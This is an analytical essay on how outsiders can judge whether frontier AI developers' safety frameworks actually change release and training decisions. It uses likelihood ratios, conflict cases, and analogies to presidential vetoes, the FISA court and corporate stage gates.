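# How to tell whether an AI developer's safety process changes its decisions

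## What a safety process decides and when it has changed a decision

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies say they check each new model for serious dangers before they train it further, use it internally or release it to the public. Each developer sets the rules for these checks in its safety framework, a published document that covers which risks the company tests for, what results trigger action and who decides. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA.

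Safety frameworks deal with severe harm rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. In that framework, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The usual worries are biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down.

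A company can have a safety framework and still not follow it when doing so would hurt its business. In a binding process, adverse findings usually override commercial plans, whereas a rubber-stamp process approves what the company was going to do anyway. The company can run the same tests and publish the same kind of report in either case, so anyone judging the process needs to look at the decisions that came out of it.

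### One model, from test to release

OpenAI's process for Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, illustrates the steps. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, which are tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest trouble. High scores alone do not decide the outcome. OpenAI says its staff also consider attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour and evaluations by third parties, and then reach a "holistic judgment".

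The judgment concerns a threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised to act. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and must also have safeguards during development, long before the company has a product to sell.

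The next step is the finding, which describes the model but leaves open what the company will do. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and slowed its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. After more evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

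The next step is a recommendation, which at OpenAI comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its advice can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. That range doesn't include outright refusal, so an adverse recommendation will usually mean waiting or making changes before deployment.

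OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a few, keep it for the company's own use, or do none of these. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers.

A gate is a point where a model may not move to the next stage until the safety process has given its finding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and gates fit naturally between those stages. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems. It matters because a model that helps build its successor, or has wide access to company computers, can do damage before it reaches any customer.

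Developers require safety approval at different points. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that could help criminals or terrorists needs approval of its deployment safeguards only before release outside the company. A model that could greatly speed up AI research or escape human control also needs that approval before high-risk internal use. Neither rule covers further training, for which the company asks only that the model be adequately secured against theft and tampering.

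Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes its fullest assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections around them. Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model can already have been in use for weeks by then.

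### Who recommends, who decides, who can reverse

OpenAI separates roles most clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, so a reversal would have to come from the committee or the full board. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. In November it was still using the framework's Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber.

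At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only after they have decided.

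The one exception is when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. In all other cases the policy gives neither body a procedure for reversing the decision, although any company's board can overrule its executives if it is willing to. The Trust can also require an outside review. These rules come from version 3.4, in force since July 2026, which builds on a complete rewrite from February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, says that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The present policy's firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

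Google DeepMind's framework does not name who decides on deployment. Deployment goes ahead once "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, and Google DeepMind covers the whole governance structure in one paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. It is unclear whether this forum is also the governance function in the framework, who advises it and who could overturn its approval. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, criticises the governance section as thin and notes how much still depends on internal judgment.

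### What counts as a changed decision

A safety process changed a decision if the developer acted differently from how it would have acted with the same staff, customers and laws but no safety process. Differences in timing, in who gets access, and in which protections the model has all count.

Nobody can observe D₀. The nearest substitute is a plan written before the safety finding, with a launch date and lists of intended customers and protections. It is imperfect because plans also slip for reasons unrelated to safety, and people who know a review is coming may plan for it. Three invented cases show how the definition works.

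Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. Its safety team asks for two more weeks of testing, but the company also lacks the computing power to serve customers until 1 April. The model comes out that day, and the company credits its caution for the month's delay. The safety process did not change the release date, because the company would have had to wait until 1 April even without the tests. If the tests had lasted until 15 April, the process would have delayed the release by two weeks beyond 1 April, when the company could otherwise have launched.

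Suppose safety reviewers require identity checks for every customer who wants a model's hacking tools. The product team had put the same checks in its specification a month earlier to reduce payment fraud. The checks may do a lot of good, but D and D₀ are the same. If the checks later start to drive customers away, and the product team wants to drop them but can't because of the safety requirement, the process has changed that later decision.

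The hardest case is a model that its own team withdraws a week before the review, when no reviewer has yet recommended anything. The process changed the decision if the team withdrew the model because early test results made it expect to fail, but not if the reason was that the model was no better than the one it was meant to replace. An outsider cannot tell which reason the team had, and it may have had both. A note from the time of the withdrawal would be good evidence, much stronger than what someone recalls after the company has begun to advertise its caution.

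The decisions about the missing computing power and the identity checks reveal little because safety and commercial interests favored the same choice. The useful decisions are conflict cases, where the safety finding and the commercial plan favored different choices, as when a product is ready and customers are waiting but the reviewers want the company to stop.

### Recommendation against outcome

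A simple table sorts decisions by what the reviewers recommended and what the company then did, assuming the company had planned to go ahead. "Go" means going ahead as planned. "Hold" means anything more cautious, such as releasing later, to fewer users or with an additional safeguard, or not releasing at all. A recommendation to release only with stronger protections therefore counts as "hold" and belongs in the bottom row.

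| | Outcome: go | Outcome: hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation: go** | Agreement: nearly uninformative about the process | Restraint that leadership chose and the process did not impose |
| **Recommendation: hold** | Override: leadership went ahead against the recommendation | A finding that prevailed over the plan |

Most of what developers announce falls into the go/go cell. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic said in August 2026 that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary so long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A strict process that found the protections adequate would have produced this result, and so would a process that approves everything. The result therefore barely helps distinguish the two, even if a reader finds the report persuasive about the models. Go/go results are not completely uninformative, because a team may have added protections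 in advance to earn its "go".

The bottom row contains the conflict cases, where the two kinds of process differ. A developer would most like to show a hold/hold result, but it counts as a changed decision only if the developer really planned to go ahead. The launch that had to wait for computing power would fall in this cell even though the safety process didn't change the decision. Astra's slower release seems to belong there, since OpenAI acted on a threshold that it could not rule out. To confirm this, an auditor would want the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the release date that OpenAI had in mind before the finding.

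Hold/go, where the process recommends holding and the company goes ahead, is an override. OpenAI's framework explicitly lets leadership reject the group's advice. An override can be the right decision, as reviewers are sometimes too cautious or work from old information, but repeated overrides would be the most direct evidence that a process does not bind the company. Overrides are easier to detect at some companies than at others. At OpenAI one body recommends and another decides, so a disagreement should leave a trace. At Anthropic the officer responsible for the policy is one of the two people who decide, and an objection from the experts below them might show only in the internal criticism that goes to the board and the Trust.

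In the go/hold cell, the reviewers had no objection and the leadership stopped anyway. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause development or deployment where no commitment requires it, and says the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Such restraint, though perhaps admirable, is evidence about the people in charge at the time. A new chief executive, or the same one under more financial pressure, could choose differently without breaking any rule. Leaders can also wait for commercial reasons and call it caution.

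The table misses some conflicts because commercial competition can affect the safety finding itself. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little danger. Anthropic's marginal-risk argument is similar. The argument may be sound, but reviewers who accept it have resolved the conflict before they make their recommendation, so the table records the case as go/go. To find such cases, an auditor needs the reviewers' estimate of the risk before any comparison with rivals. Anthropic commits to analysing absolute risk in its Risk Reports and acknowledging when it is significant.

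### What outsiders can see

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. A researcher can ask for help with a cyberattack a thousand times, count the refusals and let somebody else repeat the experiment. These tests provide evidence about D, what the company released. The earlier plan, the recommendation and the arguments about them are recorded in internal messages, minutes and drafts. Outside testers can't tell from a refusal whether safety reviewers demanded it or the product team wanted it all along. They also can't test a model that the company blocked or kept for its own staff unless the company invites them to.

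Published reports close part of this gap. Anthropic removes some passages from its Risk Reports before publishing them, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, and discloses each removal. At least 200 employees receive the complete text. Anthropic must get full outside review only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and so much has been removed that readers could not judge the conclusions. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right two people signed a decision without checking whether the safety finding had changed it.

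OpenAI has begun to let outsiders work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as their developers intend), the company's safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors will also have discussions with employees, so they may well hear how particular decisions were made. But they could examine all three subjects thoroughly without learning what release date OpenAI had planned before it received a safety finding.

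## How much a count of changed decisions proves

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that ten of its decisions reached a gate last year and that the safety process changed one of them. The regulator has the count but not the original plans or the arguments. How much the count proves depends on how likely a binding process would be to produce it, compared with a rubber stamp. All the percentages in the calculations here are made up for illustration.

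### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists often have to judge which of two claims fits the evidence better. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, the number of matching fibres gives 50 times more support to the claim that something happened in the living room than to the claim that it happened in the bedroom. This figure is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

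The likelihood ratio is the probability of the developer's record if its safety process binds, divided by the probability of the same record if the process is a rubber stamp. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the process binds, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is a rubber stamp, and a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence either way.

The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the formula that connects such a ratio to a belief:

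odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Someone who thinks a process is equally likely to be binding or a rubber stamp starts at odds of 1 to 1. A record that is four times as likely under a binding process as under a rubber stamp moves them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that it is binding. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 10 moves to 4 to 10, or about 29%, and still thinks the process is probably a rubber stamp.

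In its guidance *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales warns experts not to confuse the ratio with the final odds, a mistake it calls the prosecutor's fallacy. It also tells experts to assign probabilities to the possible observations before they examine anything. Similarly, an auditor could write down, before opening the record, how often a binding process should have changed this developer's decisions.

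### When no decision has changed

Suppose a binding process changes a share q of decisions, and assume for now that a rubber stamp changes none. The probability that any one decision goes unchanged is then 1 − q if the process is binding and 1 if it is a rubber stamp. If the decisions are independent, seeing no changes in n decisions multiplies the odds that the process is binding by (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten decisions and q at 20%, the multiplier is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Someone who began at even odds should then think a rubber stamp is roughly nine times as likely as a binding process. With q at 2%, the multiplier is 0.82, and the same person's probability that the process is binding falls only from 50% to 45%.

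A lack of changed decisions is therefore strong evidence against a safety process only if problems were likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues in a passage quoted by Econlib that the absence of an observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce it. Fossils form rarely, so a gap in the fossil record proves little. A developer whose models came close to a dangerous threshold several times in a year should have had decisions to change. But if a developer's teams fix problems before they reach a gate, q may be low even though the process binds.

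But if a rubber stamp never changes a decision, it produces an unbroken run of approvals with probability 1. Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never above 1, such a run can't be evidence that the process binds. An essay by Yudkowsky at Read the Sequences criticises a similar argument, that the absence of sabotage confirms the existence of a hidden group of saboteurs. The absence of sabotage is more probable if there is no such group, even though a group might well be biding its time. Likewise, a developer's explanation of why its process never had to intervene may remove most of the suspicion, but it doesn't turn the run of approvals into evidence that the process binds.

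One can also leave q open and ask which rates of change the record rules out. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the method to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single disaster. If the true rate is r, the probability of no events in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval:

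r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safety process changed none of ten decisions, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of changed decisions is about 26%. If the true rate were higher, ten decisions would include at least one change more than 95% of the time. For zero changes in 30 decisions, the limit is about 10%. Above 30 decisions, dividing 3 by the number of decisions gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

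| Decisions, none changed | Multiplier if q = 20% | Multiplier if q = 5% | Multiplier if q = 2% | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 10% |

Eypasch and colleagues examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Because the samples were small, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

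AI developers have even smaller samples, because they release few major models a year. A year with four decisions and no changes doesn't rule out even a process that changes half of all decisions. At four decisions a year, the multiplier would fall below 0.05 only after three and a half years without a change if q is 20%, and after more than 37 years if q is 2%. By then the developer would have different models, and probably different rules and managers. The sample is larger if it also includes decisions about internal deployment and further training, though many of those decisions will concern the same model.

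When surgeons count disasters, the upper limit is the cautious figure to use. Here the event is a changed decision, so the upper limit of 26% is the figure most favorable to the developer, and the record is also consistent with a rate of zero.

The limit also ignores everything known beforehand, so it isn't a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible in medical scans. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When they included that figure and a judgment that the new agent was very unlikely to be more than five times as risky, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

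With ten cases and no events, several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral gave upper limits on the event rate ranging from almost zero to 24%. A conclusion drawn from ten unchanged decisions can depend just as much on prior opinion, so whoever reports one should also report what they assumed.

A count of zero also proves less if nobody looked hard for changed decisions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A company log that includes only cancelled launches would miss a safeguard that reviewers added. Withheld entries also weaken the evidence. In an example from *Missing data as data*, a report of no burglaries means less when it comes from 10% of a city's population than from 99%.

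### Delays that had other causes

If a rubber stamp is a process that never changes a decision, one real change proves that a developer's safety process is more than a rubber stamp. But outsiders usually see only the developer's claim that safety changed a decision, and a developer can make that claim about a delay that had another cause.

Such delays are common. In 2024 Anthropic expected to release a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, chief executive Dario Amodei later said only that it would arrive "at some point". Bloomberg reported that the timetable was slipping, and the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it to improve a smaller one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which relays both reports,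 points out that large models cost more to run, so a company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one. Neither article gives safety as the reason. A less scrupulous company could have said it was taking extra time for safety, and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

Suppose a rubber-stamp developer falsely credits 5% of its decisions to safety, while a binding developer truthfully reports changes in 20%. A claimed change is then four times as likely at the binding developer (20% against 5%). A decision with no claimed change is slightly more likely at the rubber stamp (95% against 80%), so each one multiplies the odds of "binding" by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. For k claimed changes in n decisions, the likelihood ratio is:

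(0.20/0.05)ᵏ × (0.80/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One claimed change in ten decisions gives a ratio of 4 × 0.84⁹, or about 0.85. That is slight evidence against "binding", because we would expect a binding developer to report about two changes. Two claims give a ratio of about 4, and three give about 19. On these numbers, a developer that advertises a single delay from a year of ten decisions has shown almost nothing, even if the delay was genuine.

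The binding developer may exaggerate too. If it falsely credits safety with changing 5% of the decisions that safety did not change, it claims 24% in all, and the ratios become 0.64 for one claim and 23 for three. The rubber stamp's rate of false claims matters more. If the binding developer reports truthfully but the rubber stamp's rate is 10% instead of 5%, three claims in ten give a ratio of only about 3.5. At 20%, both developers make claims equally often, so the count cannot distinguish them.

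When genuine changes are rare, claims of changed decisions can count against the developer. With q at 2% and false claims at 5%, one claim in ten gives a ratio of about 0.5, because most such claims would come from rubber stamps. Evidence about the cause of one delay, such as a dated plan, can be worth more than several additional claims.

### Why conflict cases carry most of the information

Political scientists once had a similar argument about who runs a city or a country. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, complained that the theory of a secret ruling elite could take a form that was almost impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turned out not to rule, a believer could say that hidden leaders stood behind them, and then that others stood behind those. Dahl wanted his opponents, the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, to test their claims on "an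 array of specific cases". The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who quotes this demand, thinks Dahl dismissed both men too hastily, but the demand itself is reasonable.

A critic of AI developers can make the same mistake by treating every approval as proof of a rubber stamp and every delay as being for show. The critic can avoid this by looking at cases where safety conflicted with the developer's other goals, and by stating beforehand how often a genuine process and an empty one would each decide in favor of safety.

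Suppose safety prevails in 80% of conflict cases at a developer whose safety process is binding, and in 20% at one whose process is a rubber stamp. The second figure is above zero because a launch that reviewers wanted to stop may be delayed for another reason, or because management gives way when a delay matters little. In any given conflict case, safety is then four times as likely to prevail at the binding developer and four times as likely to lose at the rubber stamp.

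Four wins in five conflict cases give a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1 in favour of "binding". One win in five gives 1 to 64. Five cases can therefore move someone from even odds to more than 98% confidence in either direction, while a hundred go/go decisions would barely change the odds.

The same count of changed decisions can support opposite conclusions. If a developer changed one decision in ten, and that was the only conflict case, the ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of "binding". If there were three other conflict cases and none was decided in favour of safety, the ratio is 16 to 1 against. A press release that mentions the one changed decision would read the same in both cases. An auditor therefore needs to know how many conflicts there were as well as how many were decided in favour of safety, and has to identify the conflicts from the finding and the plan, without looking at the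 outcome.

These ratios compare two extremes, and many real processes will lie between them. Safety prevailing in four of five conflicts is only about 2.6 times as likely under the 80% process as under one in which it prevails half the time. After five such cases, a regulator can be fairly sure that the process is not a rubber stamp but still have little idea how often safety prevails.

### Decisions that are not independent

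Multiplying the ratios assumes that each decision is independent evidence, but a developer's decisions tend to be related. One model may pass several gates, the same people may decide at each gate, and a worrying ability may appear in every model of a generation.

A run of unchanged decisions is weaker evidence against a binding process if changes cluster in time. A binding developer might have quiet periods, when nothing needs changing, and difficult periods, when the process changes 40% of decisions. If the two are equally common, the process still changes 20% of decisions on average. But ten unchanged decisions in a row become quite likely, because they may all fall in a quiet period. The multiplier rises from 0.11 to about 0.50.

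A run of wins can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If the four wins for safety were four stages of one dispute over one model, they count as roughly one win. Combined with the single loss, they give a ratio of 1 instead of 64, so the record no longer favours either explanation. The auditor should group decisions that share a model and a disagreement before multiplying the ratios.

A change of leadership can also make past decisions weaker evidence. Suppose safety won four conflicts under one chief executive and lost the first one under a successor. The full record gives 64 to 1, but the only case under the present leadership gives 1 to 4. The old wins are still some evidence if the same rules and reviewers remain, but weaker evidence if they depended on one person's judgment. A decision that followed from a standing rule is better evidence of what the developer will do next than one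 its leaders improvised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The ratio also depends on the assumed percentages. If safety wins 60% of conflicts at a binding developer and 40% at a rubber stamp, four wins in five give a ratio of about 3.4 instead of 64. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) proposes reading the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as saying that absence is typically not *objective* evidence, meaning evidence that rests on objective likelihoods. The value of q for an AI developer is a matter of judgment, so two careful people can calculate different ratios from the same absence of evidence.

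The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance offers a sensible way to report such judgments. Experts with good data give a number, and those with limited data that others can inspect give an order of magnitude. Experts who have only their own experience describe the strength of the evidence in words and say that other experts may differ. Most assessments of AI developers would currently fall into this last group. An auditor who found four wins in five could report strong support for "binding" and list the assumptions, but should not present "64 to 1" in the conclusion as a measured figure.

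### What the change cost

So far every changed decision has counted equally, but some are stronger evidence than others. A developer whose safety process is a rubber stamp can easily add a week of testing when no launch is near, but giving up a flagship product would hurt it. Game theorists use the term "costly signal" for an action that is credible because of what the actor gives up to take it. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains that those who care less about an issue are unwilling to make such a sacrifice, so making it sets apart those who care more.

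A delayed launch costs a company money straight away, but a commitment can also harm the company later if it backs down. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes pledges that would damage the party that made them politically, financially or in reputation if it broke them. A public promise not to train a model before it meets a security standard works this way, provided that outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

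The likelihood ratio depends on how burdensome the change is for the developer. Suppose a developer with a binding safety process would accept a burdensome delay in 50% of the cases where reviewers ask for one, and a developer whose process is a rubber stamp would accept in 2%. Accepting one such delay then has a likelihood ratio of 25. For an easy request, the figures might be 90% and 60%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. It would take eight independent easy concessions to match the one burdensome delay.

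Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also said it had postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A simple count would give these decisions equal weight. If Amodei is right about the competition, the training delay could be stronger evidence than a short launch delay that lost few customers.

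A signal is credible to the extent that the company expected, when it decided, to lose more than it gained. Anthropic's research continues on a smaller scale during the delay, which reduces the loss. The delay may also bring goodwill from regulators, customers and employees, and a developer whose safety process is a rubber stamp might accept losing six weeks if it expected enough goodwill in return. The company would also have lost little if it could not have begun training in November anyway.

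## Why a process that rarely blocks anything may still bind

A developer whose safety process has never blocked a model can object that counting blocks leaves out most of what the process does. Its teams know the rules and the reviewers, so they fix or drop plans that would fail long before review and submit only those that deserve to pass. If this is true, a strict process can have the same record as one that approves everything, and it will produce fewer refusals as staff come to understand it better.

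### Influence without refusals

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich retold a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked nearly all of its influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and they avoided reversals by guessing those reactions correctly. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

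Friedrich's argument requires at least one reversal that an observer can trace to a particular person or group. From that reversal, he infers that they probably influence many other decisions too. The Venezuela dispute was evidence that the public could force the Foreign Office to back down. A safety process that has never visibly changed anything doesn't meet Friedrich's condition, so its developer can't rely on his argument.

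The American president's veto is the best-studied example. A bill he vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber of Congress vote to override him. Suppose the government spends $40 billion a year on a programme, the president would like $50 billion and Congress would like $100 billion. If he minds overspending and underspending equally, he prefers the present $40 billion to anything above $60 billion. If Congress knows this and can't override him, its best option is to pass a bill for just under $60 billion, which he signs. The president's power to veto has then cut the bill by more than $40 billion from what Congress wanted, without his having to use it.

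Vetoes tend to occur when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on an override vote. The political scientist Charles Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reports 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. Among very important bills at times when the two parties shared control of the government, the rate was as high as 20%. Someone who knew only the 2% figure would badly underestimate how much the veto matters in a serious conflict.

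It is much harder to measure how far Congress adjusts its bills in advance. As Cameron points out, every president has had the veto, so nobody can compare Congress's behaviour with and without it. An auditor has the same difficulty with D₀, the decision a developer would have made without its safety process. But presidents often publicly threaten to veto a bill unless Congress changes it, and researchers can check what Congress does next.

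Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied 443 bills from 1945 to 1992. They searched presidential papers, legislative histories and newspapers for veto threats, and found that presidents had threatened 106 of the bills. They then checked whether Congress had changed the provisions the president objected to.

| Congress's response to the threat | President signed | President vetoed | Total |
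|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Some concessions | 27 | 36 | 63 |
| Met all the objections | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A count of vetoes would leave out the 37 bills that Congress changed and the president then signed. The table understates how common such bills were because the researchers chose a disproportionate number of vetoed bills. After correcting for this, they estimated that 53% of threatened bills ended with some concessions and a signature. The top row shows that the president vetoed the bill every time Congress ignored a threat, so Congress had good reason to take threats seriously.

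The study covers only bills that Congress passed, so it can't show how many bills Congress dropped because of a threat. Later research suggests threats can be common even when vetoes are rare. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that presidents routinely threatened bills in the three decades up to 2016, while the number of vetoes fell sharply.

A count of refusals can also exaggerate influence. Most of the 304 vetoes in Grover Cleveland's first term rejected bills that gave veterans' benefits to individuals who didn't qualify, and Cameron thinks that even together these vetoes didn't amount to much. Congress also sometimes sends the president a popular bill because it wants voters to see him veto it. A developer could similarly raise its count of blocked releases by submitting models that nobody was eager to release.

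### A court with an approval rate above 99%

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides in secret whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. In 1996 the court approved all 839 of the government's applications without modification, according to the Department of Justice (1997). The Washington Times (2018) counted only 21 rejections in the court's first four decades or so, which earned it a reputation as a rubber stamp.

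In two letters to Congress, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained why the official approval rate was misleading. The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer reviews it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or give up. The annual statistics counted only final applications, so they left out the changes the government had made and the proposals it had abandoned before that stage.

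The court had just begun to count the changes. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted to it, either to the government's information or to the powers the government received. The count excluded corrections of typing errors.

The two ways of counting still give very different results. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reports that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of the orders, or about 3%. The same document gives the courts' own figures, which start from the proposals. Of 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39%. Of the three requests for business records, the Department of Justice counts none as modified,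 while the courts count all three.

In 2024 the court modified or partly denied about 24% of the applications it decided and refused none outright, according to figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The office's report for that year explains that a modification can mean a shorter period of surveillance, a different description of the target or a new duty to report back. Denials include proposals that the government dropped after learning that the court wouldn't approve them.

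Different counting rules can also make a court look suddenly stricter. The Washington Times contrasted the court's 21 rejections in its early decades with 26 full and 50 partial denials in 2017 alone. But the 2017 figures came from the courts, while the earlier official statistics covered only final applications. If the courts already counted abandoned proposals as denials in 2017, part of the increase came from the change in counting method.

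Even the courts' count understates the court's influence. It leaves out cases where the government strengthened its application, for example by adding facts about a suspect, without changing the order it requested. It also leaves out requests that government lawyers never drafted because they expected the court to refuse.

None of this proves that the court is strict enough. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was pushing back on. An extra report and a much shorter period of surveillance both count as modifications, though the government may barely notice the first and strongly resist the second. Walton himself warned that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

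James Boasberg, another judge who served on the court, gave examples of the questions in remarks that Law360 reported. Judges might ask how an agency knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer, or that a contact between two people was not innocent. He said the court required changes to about 20% of applications. Such questions can protect someone the government had no reason to watch, but a few examples from a judge defending his court don't show how often they do.

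Low refusal rates also occur outside secret courts. Walton pointed out that from 2008 to 2012, judges in ordinary criminal cases refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications. That rate is equally consistent with careful courts and well-prepared police, or with judges who are too trusting.

Similar problems arise wherever reviewers can ask for changes. Under US federal rules, research ethics boards can approve a proposed study on people, disapprove it or require changes before approving it, so a count of disapprovals would miss a safer dose or a clearer consent form. In environmental assessment, the change can come before any formal review. Road planners who know they must report the effects on a wetland may move the route before they submit anything, and only their earlier maps would show the original route.

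### Product gates that stop very little

Manufacturers and other companies often divide the development of a new product into stages and hold a meeting, called a stage gate, between stages to decide whether the project should continue. McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'* claims that companies rarely delay or halt funding at a traditional stage gate. A manager could reply, as an AI developer might, that teams drop weak projects before the meeting.

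McKinsey's less flattering explanation is that the meetings often do little more than check the product's progress, and that the people who would have to make a decision are often absent. Staff come to see the gates as formalities. McKinsey recommends its own kind of gate instead, so it has some interest in describing the usual kind as weak.

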